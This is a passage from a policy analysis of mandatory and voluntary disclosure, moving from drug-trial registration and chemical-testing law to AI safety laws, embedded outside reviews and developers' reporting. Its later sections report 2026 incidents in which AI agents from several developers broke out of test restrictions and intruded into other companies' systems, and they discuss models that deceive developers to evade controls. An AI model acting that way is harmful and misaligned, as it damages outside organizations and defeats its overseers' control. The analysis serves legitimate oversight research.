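Registration limits selective reporting because the sponsor commits itself before it knows the result. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a sponsor that can choose which outcome to emphasize afterwards will usually be able to report a success. If it must name one primary outcome in advance, the chance of a false success is 5%. Readers of a registry also learn how many trials took place, which readers didn't know in the earlier example of a developer that ran ten tests and published the best.

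The effect can be large. FDAnews' *NIH Study Tracks Clinical Trials Outcomes to Preregistration Requirement* describes 25 trials published after 2000, 12 of which found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure. Those 12 might have been reported as successes if the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards.

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that the published account will match the registry entry. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the registry with articles in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the large Phase 3 trials they examined. Some of these discrepancies may be accidental, but the registry lets outsiders find them.

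### A duty with almost no fines

Many sponsors ignore the law or comply late. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results in the database (FDA news release, 2026). In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. The Good Men Project cites an analysis in which as many as 59% of covered trials missed the deadline for posting results.

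The maximum fine is $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. But the FDA had sent only eight formal notices of noncompliance by April 2026, by King & Spalding's count, and The Good Men Project reports that it had never fined anyone. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent in October. That makes about one formal notice for every 300 trials in the March reminders.

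Fines may also have become harder to impose. Morgan Lewis' *ClinicalTrials.gov recent action may signal increased attention from FDA on trial data* (2025) says a Supreme Court decision, SEC v. Jarkesy, may limit agencies' power to impose penalties through internal procedures. It adds that listed companies may have to tell investors about a notice, which could worry some companies more than the fine.

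Even so, reporting rose after 2017. The table gives the main changes that Cunningham and colleagues found in company-sponsored trials. The first three rows group trials by when they finished, and the rest by when they started.

| | 2010–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with public results within two years | 68% | 78% |
| The same, successful trials only | 85% | 92% |
| The same, failed or inconclusive trials only | 60% | 75% |
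| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | almost 70% | under 50% |
| Sites recruiting for a Phase 2 cancer trial after two years | about 8 | under 4 |

The timing suggests that the rule caused the extra reporting. Reporting rates in the two periods are similar for the first year after a trial ends, then diverge at the legal deadline, when companies release many unsuccessful results at once. Reporting rose even more for trials that no company sponsored, from about 20% within two years to about 60%. A duty to report can therefore work with hardly any punishment, perhaps because many organizations obey a clear rule once they know it applies to them.

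Fewer trials went unreported after the change, but non-reporting was still a sign of failure. If a third of Phase 2 trials succeed, the reporting rates in the table imply that 84% of unreported trials were failures before the change and 86% afterwards.

Phase 1 trials give a rough idea of what companies disclose without a legal duty. Cunningham and colleagues find public results for 21% of them, compared with 71% of Phase 2 trials and 80% of Phase 3 trials. The gap overstates the law's effect, because journal editors and doctors care less about small early studies.

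For drugs that reached the market, reporting improved sharply. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind neuropsychiatric drugs. Before the 2007 law applied, 10% of trials had results in the database, and of 29 trials without a positive finding, 10 went unpublished and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. Once the law applied, every trial had results in the database. Only six of those trials lacked a positive finding, too few to measure precisely how publication changed, and one of the six had a misleading write-up.

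The FDA has also begun to publish its letters rejecting drugs. Before, companies described these letters to investors in their own words. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports analysts' view that companies have since become more forthcoming about the agency's decisions. That view is an impression, not a measurement, but it fits the argument that people volunteer more when an official document could contradict them.

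### Fewer trials, and slower ones

Two studies examined whether publication rules changed the trials companies ran. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,537 company drug projects from 2002 to 2012. University researchers had already begun to disclose more because of the journals' policy, so the 2007 law should have revealed the most about diseases studied mainly by companies. For each standard deviation increase in companies' share of a disease's projects, new projects fell by 6.5% after the law, and the rate at which companies suspended existing projects rose by 4.9%.

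Deterred testing would produce this pattern, but Hsu and colleagues attribute it to companies learning from rivals' failures. Before 2007, a company was less likely to suspend a project after rivals suspended similar ones, presumably because it saw an opportunity. After 2007 this relationship reversed, mainly among companies with few recent successes. A weakness of this explanation is that the law didn't yet require companies to report results for drugs that never won approval, so the details of many failures could remain secret.

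Cunningham and colleagues also prefer an explanation based on learning. They find that companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when related trials had finished but not yet reported, but only from 2017, when results became more likely to appear. A company afraid of its own bad results would have no particular reason to wait for related trials to report.

Their broader evidence of a slowdown is less decisive because it compares one period with another. The pandemic can't have started the slowdown, since the share of trials finishing within a year had already dropped from 20–25% to about 15% for those begun in 2017. (The paper's text calls this a two-year rate, but the median was 700 days, so more than half finished within two years.) Trials without a company sponsor slowed much less, but university researchers also have less to lose from a bad result, so that comparison can't show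 whether companies were waiting for rivals or feared disclosure.

Fewer trials may help or harm patients. Hsu and colleagues find fewer serious side effects reported for drugs from the companies most exposed to the law, perhaps because those companies dropped weak projects earlier. They also estimate that more investment in the neglected diseases could have saved 7.6 million years of healthy life, assuming those diseases would have responded to investment as others did.

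It is therefore plausible but unproven that a duty to report results deters drug companies from testing, and drug trials are a poor test of the theory. The publication rules don't govern how a company designs or conducts a trial, as Gottfried (2026) notes in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*. But the approval rules do, and a company that skips the trials they require can't sell the drug. The theory applies better to optional trials, such as a comparison between an approved drug and its rival, and neither study isolates those.

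The FDA sometimes approves a drug on the understanding that the company will study it further. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them, and that most of the results became public. Companies seem to find it hard to ignore a specific duty to test a named product, even after sales have begun.

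### Chemicals that nobody had to test

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 originally imposed a duty to report with almost no duty to test. A company that learns that a chemical poses a substantial risk must tell the EPA immediately, but the original act didn't make companies look for such risks. The EPA could order tests only by writing a formal rule, after finding that existing data were inadequate and that either the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or production and exposure were substantial. When the EPA had no data on a chemical, it often couldn't show that the chemical might be dangerous, and so couldn't order the tests that would produce the data.

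About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and they stayed there. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them. Makers of new chemicals had to notify the agency before production and hand over any data they had, but only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test results. An EPA review in 1998 found a full set of basic public data for just 7% of the chemicals produced in the largest quantities.

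The theory of deterred testing predicts this, but companies would probably have tested just as little without a reporting duty, because tests cost money and few customers asked for them. Some companies also had evidence and kept it to themselves. When the EPA offered limited penalties for overdue risk reports in 1991, it received more than 10,000. Companies may have misunderstood what they had to report in many of these cases, but the duty clearly hadn't stopped them from learning about risks.

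The EPA got more data by asking companies for it than by ordering tests. In 1998 it invited companies to volunteer basic data on high-volume chemicals, and said it would try to compel tests of any chemical that no company took on. Companies agreed to cover more than 2,000 chemicals. This looks like crowding in, caused by the prospect of a testing duty, though no company volunteered to cover some of the chemicals, and the EPA still faced the old obstacles to compelling tests.

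Congress removed much of the circularity in 2016. The EPA can now order tests when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before production begins. Previously, a company could usually go ahead if the agency hadn't acted within 90 days. Congress still set no minimum list of tests, so the EPA has to decide which tests to require and justify them. It is unclear whether companies now run more tests voluntarily.

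### No data, no market

Under the European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. REACH requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies must also submit relevant information they already hold, so REACH combines a duty to test with a duty to report. Companies that sell the same substance share their data, which spreads the cost and avoids repeating experiments on animals.

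Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by 2018, the last deadline for existing ones. A duty to report can't have stopped companies from running required tests that they needed to stay in business. Companies can still avoid a test by withdrawing a substance or keeping its volume below the next threshold, and a count of registrations doesn't include those substances. We also learn little from REACH about tests that aren't required but that companies must disclose if they run them.

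The quality of the data is much less impressive. The agency checks every registration for completeness, but it examines the content of only some. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the 286 registrations it examined. It tends to pick ones that look suspect, so the rate for all registrations is probably lower. The EU has since required the agency to examine at least 20% of registrations, up from 5%.

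Many gaps arise because companies can sometimes submit an argument instead of a test. In read-across, for example, a company claims that its substance is safe because a similar one gave reassuring results. This saves money and spares animals when the argument is sound, but a company can also complete the form with a weak one. The substance usually stays on sale while the agency and the company dispute whether the argument is sound.

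### Required and reported tests for AI

An AI rule that makes developers publish whatever evaluations they ran resembles the old American chemical law. A developer that runs two tests must publish both, but it can spend less and still comply by running only one. California's SB 53 leans this way, because large developers write their own safety frameworks and publish summaries of the assessments they made under them. The EU AI Act leans toward a duty to test, because providers of the most capable models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behavior. Neither law prescribes a detailed list of tests the way REACH does.

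Combining a duty to test with a duty to report can protect required tests but discourage exploratory ones. If a law names five tests and makes developers publish everything else they find, they will run those five. An engineer who suggests a sixth, for a hazard nobody has studied, is proposing a test that the law doesn't require and that could bring bad publicity. Drug law eases this problem by exempting Phase 1 trials from public reporting, but outsiders then see few of the results. An AI law could similarly let developers report exploratory tests to the regulator in confidence and publish only the required ones.

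Developers could also register tests in advance by filing the questions, the model version, the effort they planned to spend and the score that would count as alarming. They could then no longer drop an awkward test unnoticed, or decide afterwards that a bad score was acceptable.

Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs patients and an ethics board's approval, so outsiders can usually learn that it exists. An AI developer can run a test privately in an afternoon, see the result, and then register the test as if it had not yet been run. An inspector could catch this by comparing the register with the developer's computing records. A regulator could also keep some test questions secret until the official run, but it would need enough expertise to write them.

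None of this ensures that a test is any good. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous capability, and a thorough test finds it in 80% of those models while a weak test finds it in 20%. A model that passes the thorough test has an 83% chance of being safe, but one that passes the weak test has only a 56% chance, up from 50% before testing. If the law requires only that the developer run a test, a developer that mainly wants to release its model will choose the weak one, because it is cheaper and a dangerous model passes it 80% of the time.

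Legislators can specify how much effort a developer must put into a test as well as which test to run, for example by requiring a minimum amount of expert time or additional training of the model to bring out the capability. But a fixed requirement goes out of date quickly in AI, and a general one, such as the EU's reference to the state of the art, leaves the regulator to argue over each case. The European Chemicals Agency has such arguments about substances that may stay on the market for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model before the regulator finishes reading the report. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't recall it.

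## What AI developers have disclosed under voluntary arrangements and new laws

By late 2026, California and the European Union could both demand safety evidence from AI developers, but only the EU could send in its own testers. The American state laws mostly specify what developers must report. Developers have also volunteered evidence that these laws don't clearly require, including accounts of their models breaking into other companies' systems. It is hard to tell whether the laws encouraged these voluntary disclosures.

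### What the European Union can demand

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models and adds duties for those with the most capable models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this group. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

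Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that a provider must keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents weren't enough, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

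These articles provide for both document demands and independent tests. In Frenkel and colleagues' model, document demands tend to crowd out voluntary disclosure, but independent tests need not. The effect of either on disclosure depends on outsiders learning what the inspector found, but the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A hospital choosing an AI model may therefore never learn that the Commission examined it. The Commission can also make a request without announcing it, so the number of published findings will be a poor guide to how often it uses the power.

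The Commission's access is weakest for models that a developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the Act and its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must write a detailed report on each model they put on the market. For internal models, the main document is a more general safety framework, and the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. The Commission can demand more, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

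### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers may therefore publish less, as the German firms outside the accounting rules did.

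A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

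Developers give other evidence only to the state. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From January 2027, the Office must publish an anonymized annual overview.

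Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original for five years. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. It gives the company no safe harbor, since nothing in it stops the attorney general from using an incident report against the developer that filed it. In that respect it offers less protection than the Danish aviation law.

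SB 53's text provides few ways to verify what developers disclose, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify". It doesn't give officials a right to demand a developer's test logs, enter its offices or test its models, and Kwon and Casper conclude that it has no independent verification mechanism. The law relies instead on whistleblowers, a ban on materially false or misleading statements, and fines of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general has to seek in court. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU Act.

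SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't list the assessments they must make. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a duty discourages testing. The law partly addresses this problem by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the developer assesses internal risks, and by letting the state fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid the fine by promising less.

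New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, instead of California's 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make detailed rules. According to BillTrack50, large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and help pay for it, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could become a more capable regulator than California's because it has its own funding and can change the rules as it learns. Kwon and Casper, writing before New York had finished amending the law, noted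 that filing would show officials which developers exist but not which models they use internally.

Illinois goes furthest of the three. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits begin only in January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to have and follow a safety framework. A developer with a modest framework could therefore pass without having done much testing.

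| | When duties begin | Who receives confidential reports | Independent check on developers' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office | Document requests and official model evaluations |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | None, apart from whistleblowers and lawsuits |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | None specified, though the office can make rules |
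| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | A state agency | Annual audit by an outside firm |

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers release the same models across the country. If so, a study comparing disclosure between American states will find little difference. The laws' staggered start dates are more useful for comparison. The New York and Illinois rules are not in force in 2026, so they can't explain a change in disclosure that year unless developers were responding to them in advance, which is possible because developers knew the rules were coming.

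### Access that developers grant voluntarily

Before these laws, outside testing depended on developers' consent, and most of it still does. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI institute access to major new models before and after release, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models under similar voluntary arrangements. Developers decide how much access to offer and may withdraw it, so these agreements differ from the EU's evaluation power even when the tests are identical.

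On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord may lead companies to hire auditors, but outsiders will learn little from the audits unless companies also publish the results.

Some developers have begun to give independent evaluators deeper access voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes reviews in which these evaluators work at a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They can question staff, read internal records and test the systems that monitor the developer's own AI agents. Outside evaluators have usually tested a model remotely before its release, which reveals little about how the developer uses and supervises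 models internally.

Evaluators have carried out at least two such reviews. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to test part of its system for monitoring internal agents. The reviewer found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one within a day. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI agreed to extend it. The investigators still couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

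In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside reviewers continuously and giving them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. He presented this as a way to verify that developers follow the safety practices they announce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to much less.

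Amodei's reasoning resembles the confirmation effect, but these checks are voluntary, so developers can want verification before any regulator requires it. That makes it harder to attribute what the reviewers later publish to mandatory access.

Laws can also give developers more reason to grant this voluntary access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an embedded review may produce evidence for a developer's SB 53 reports on internal use. A developer that wouldn't gain enough in reputation and useful advice to justify hosting a review might still host one if it also reduced the work of preparing compulsory reports. The stress-tested European banks may have disclosed more for a similar reason.

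### What reviewers may publish

Developers' willingness to host reviewers probably depends on what the reviewers can tell the public. Charnock and colleagues set out four options: publishing nothing, announcing only that the review took place, publishing a summary, or publishing a detailed report with the evidence behind each conclusion. They expect developers to be less willing to participate when reports are more detailed, because publication can expose trade secrets, security weaknesses and embarrassing failures. They also expect developers to hesitate if reviewers may take serious findings to the government.

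If hosting reviewers is voluntary, even a well-meaning company that lets them in risks bad publicity and lawsuits that it could avoid by refusing. Evaluators' records can also end up in court. For example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report it had commissioned on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues conclude that these risks could reduce both the number of developers that host reviewers and the access they allow. A law requiring every large developer to host reviewers would remove the advantage of refusing, but developers would still fear what the reviewers might find.

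They suggest several ways to make developers more willing to be reviewed. A developer could check a draft for factual errors, redact genuinely sensitive details and publish its own response. An exit clause could even let it block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review.

The disclosure game suggests that an exit clause may suppress less information than it appears to. Once the public knows that reviewers spent three weeks at a company, the company can't plausibly claim to have nothing to report. If developers blocked reports only when the findings were bad, outsiders would assume the worst about any blocked report, so most developers would allow publication. In practice, a developer might also block a report to protect a trade secret, so outsiders couldn't be sure that a blocked report contained bad findings. If the developer could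 hide the review as well as the findings, outsiders wouldn't know whether a result existed.

The early reviews gave developers considerable control. OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. METR had editorial control over its broader *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on the Anthropic review and on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even so, METR removed some supporting details without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Amodei's similar proposal would allow redactions for security, legal privilege and commercial secrets, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

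All of this is informed judgment about what companies will accept. Charnock and colleagues don't measure willingness, and two reviews on different terms at different companies can't show which terms mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI also volunteered, so what persuaded them may not persuade a reluctant company. Charnock and colleagues recognize that a developer can also invite ad hoc reviews when it expects good findings.

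### The incident disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had gained access to other organizations' systems during testing. These cases are the best evidence so far on how developers handle bad news, because the incidents were serious and the law didn't clearly require developers to disclose them.

On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, but did not disclose OpenAI's involvement. Arnold and Llerena report that five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents were built on two models, one of them unreleased.

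At the end of July, Anthropic announced three incidents of its own, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic had initially missed incidents of this kind. The announcement came soon after OpenAI's. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to look for similar problems and made it riskier to stay silent about them. The victims might also have traced the breaches eventually. Either way, the announcement fits the finding in the basic models that outside news can draw out evidence a company would otherwise withhold, although Anthropic may not have known about the problem until it looked.

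The public learned of a further case in August, when NPR reported that one of Meta's models had reached the internet during a security test and compromised another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues cite the companies' own reports for the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, but only the news story for Meta's. This leaves outsiders with less detail about the Meta incident, though it doesn't show that Meta tried to hide it.

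In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach had left open, such as how the company detected the breach, what instructions the models had received and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published fuller accounts in late August. The METR and Redwood report described the agents' behavior, the investigators' methods and evidence, and how redactions affected their findings. An embedded investigation could answer questions like those Arnold and Llerena raised, but it needed OpenAI's consent because no state law obliged the company to admit investigators.

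California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and Arnold and Llerena argue that it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. All three laws define a critical safety incident the same way, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. A stolen model, for example, counts only if the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

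Each part of that definition is open to dispute. OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions, but early accounts didn't clearly show that they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the last part, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy because the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

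By the same reasoning, SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic's disclosures or a report from Meta, though we can't be sure without the details. Kwon and Casper note, however, that the EU's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life, including its use before release. A developer may therefore have had to tell the AI Office about some of these incidents, but it didn't have to tell the public.

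Even if SB 53 had applied, a compulsory report would have contained much less than the developers volunteered. California has to ask for only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York will ask for the same four things, according to IRMI. The developer would also have sent the report confidentially. What developers publish after a breach that the law clearly covers will therefore be a test of whether compulsory reporting replaces voluntary accounts. The worst outcome would be for a developer to file the short report and then decline to say more.

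Another problem with the definition is that the duty to disclose applies only if the model was deceptive and the risk has increased, which a developer often can't know until it investigates. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that reveal a safety failure. For most events they would accept a brief notice first and a full report later, to avoid distracting engineers during the emergency. They also favor giving officials investigative powers, because officials often can't know in advance which details they will need.

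They also point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, the same disadvantage that Charnock and colleagues see in hosting reviewers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed anyway, so fear of scrutiny didn't outweigh their reasons to disclose. But a comparison of this kind can include only disclosed incidents. If some developers had similar incidents and stayed silent, the record would make the industry look more open than it is.

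### Before and after the laws

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish much of what they used to volunteer, including safety frameworks and system cards. The California legislature noted in the law that major developers already published frameworks as normal practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It is therefore more useful to compare what developers publish beyond the required summaries, such as full test methods, failed tests and the raw results that let others check a conclusion.

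Developers can now be fined for not following their own safety frameworks, which could lead them to make vaguer promises. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant wording from three companies. In its 2025 framework, written before the law took effect, OpenAI says it will use independent evaluators when they are "available and feasible". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to external evaluation "as appropriate" in their 2026 frameworks. All of these phrases leave the decision to the developer, so the duty to describe outside evaluation hasn't produced a firm commitment to it in these passages. The quotations don't show that the law made anyone vaguer, because they come from different companies and OpenAI's wording was already conditional before the law took effect.

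In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known index of its kind, academic researchers score developers on what they disclose about their data, models and effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't comparable because the researchers changed the questions and added several companies that disclose little. It would also be a mistake to blame new laws for the fall, since SB 53 wasn't in force in 2025 and the EU's duties had only just begun. The index is an even weaker guide to the evidence that regulators want, because it covers training data and commercial practices as well as safety.

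Other kinds of disclosure grew during 2026. Four large developers answered a detailed questionnaire from METR about how they use AI internally and how they monitor it, and their answers included information that wasn't in their public documents. Two let reviewers embed with them and later promised to do so again. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of serious incidents that SB 53 probably didn't cover. At least for the largest companies, this is the opposite of what we would expect if mandatory disclosure were crowding out voluntary disclosure.

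The timing only partly supports the idea that the laws led developers to accept embedded reviewers. METR's first embedded review took place in March, two months after SB 53 took effect and before the summer's incidents. The public commitments to embedded reviewers came in September, after those incidents and shortly before the White House accord. If new legal duties had been the main cause, these commitments might have been expected closer to the start of the year. But companies often respond to a law before it takes effect or long after, so the timing alone can't show whether the laws were the main cause.

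Several other changes could have had the same effect:

- **Stronger models.** Developers had more alarming abilities to report, and customers and governments had more reason to ask about them. Disclosure would probably have grown under the old rules too.
- **Public incidents.** After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders knew that internal testing could go badly wrong. A developer that said nothing about its own testing looked worse than it had in June. OpenAI also reported that the incident had been very costly and had delayed its research, which gave it a reason to want outside help in preventing another.
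- **Planned stock listings.** Some developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors ask about serious risks, and a company that conceals one before a listing can face expensive lawsuits afterwards.
- **The prospect of further law.** A developer that opens its doors voluntarily may hope to show that stricter rules are unnecessary, or to influence what those rules require.

AI developers may have volunteered evidence because they expected new rules, as American chemical companies seem to have done in 1998. This would be an effect of expecting mandatory access, not of powers already in use. The developers' commitments could weaken once lawmakers lose interest, whereas disclosure that customers reward would continue.

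The record also lacks a good comparison group. SB 53, the EU Act and the voluntary pledges all concern the same few developers, which faced the same incidents at about the same time. A study might compare companies just above and below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but few frontier developers are near it, and they differ in much more than their legal duties. The record is therefore consistent with the laws increasing voluntary disclosure, having no effect on it, or reducing it somewhat while other pressures hid the reduction. A large fall in voluntary disclosure during the first year looks unlikely, however, because the kinds of evidence that the law left optional became more common.

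That conclusion doesn't extend to inspection. By the end of 2026, none of the American laws had put an outside inspector into a company, and the EU had been able to use its enforcement powers for only a few months. Customers have had little opportunity to learn that an inspector examined an AI developer and found no problems, so there is too little evidence to tell whether the confidence effect occurs.

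### How users respond to disclosure

Voluntary disclosure also depends on whether the audience uses the evidence. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market for AI systems. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made ten decisions about whether skin lesions were cancerous, ten about whether to approve loans, and ten about whether hotel reviews were fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

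Some of the systems were unreliable, or "lemons". Each group had three, six or nine lemons among its ten systems, and participants weren't told how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw a score for each system's accuracy in testing. A smaller group, whose pool contained nine lemons, also saw a score for the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

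The accuracy score was useful but incomplete, because some lemons scored well on it. With three lemons in the pool, one of the eight high-scoring systems was a lemon, so someone choosing among them at random had a 12.5% chance of getting it. The chance of getting a lemon rose to 33% with six in the pool and 75% with nine. A single test can thus become a less reliable guide as the share of bad products in a market rises.

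Seeing the accuracy score helped participants less when there were more lemons. It raised their earnings by about 36 coins per task with three lemons, 24 with six and 8 with nine, and the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The score helped people choose better systems when they used AI, but it didn't make them use AI more often. Seeing both scores raised earnings by about 91 coins in the market with nine lemons, but participants still gave the AI only 58% of the decisions, even though they could pick a system that was right 90% of the time.

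The group that saw no scores is the most relevant to the disclosure models. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. They learned little over 30 rounds, despite receiving feedback after every decision. If real customers judge undisclosed quality this badly, developers with dangerous models will lose less by staying silent than the basic game predicts, and the confidence effect will also be weaker.

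The experimenters decided what to disclose, so the study can't show whether developers would have volunteered the scores or whether a duty would have changed their decision. Participants also never saw a developer choose to withhold scores, which might have made them more suspicious than a screen without scores did. They chose systems for their own benefit and got feedback after each round. People who want to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack rarely get such feedback, and they may not be customers.
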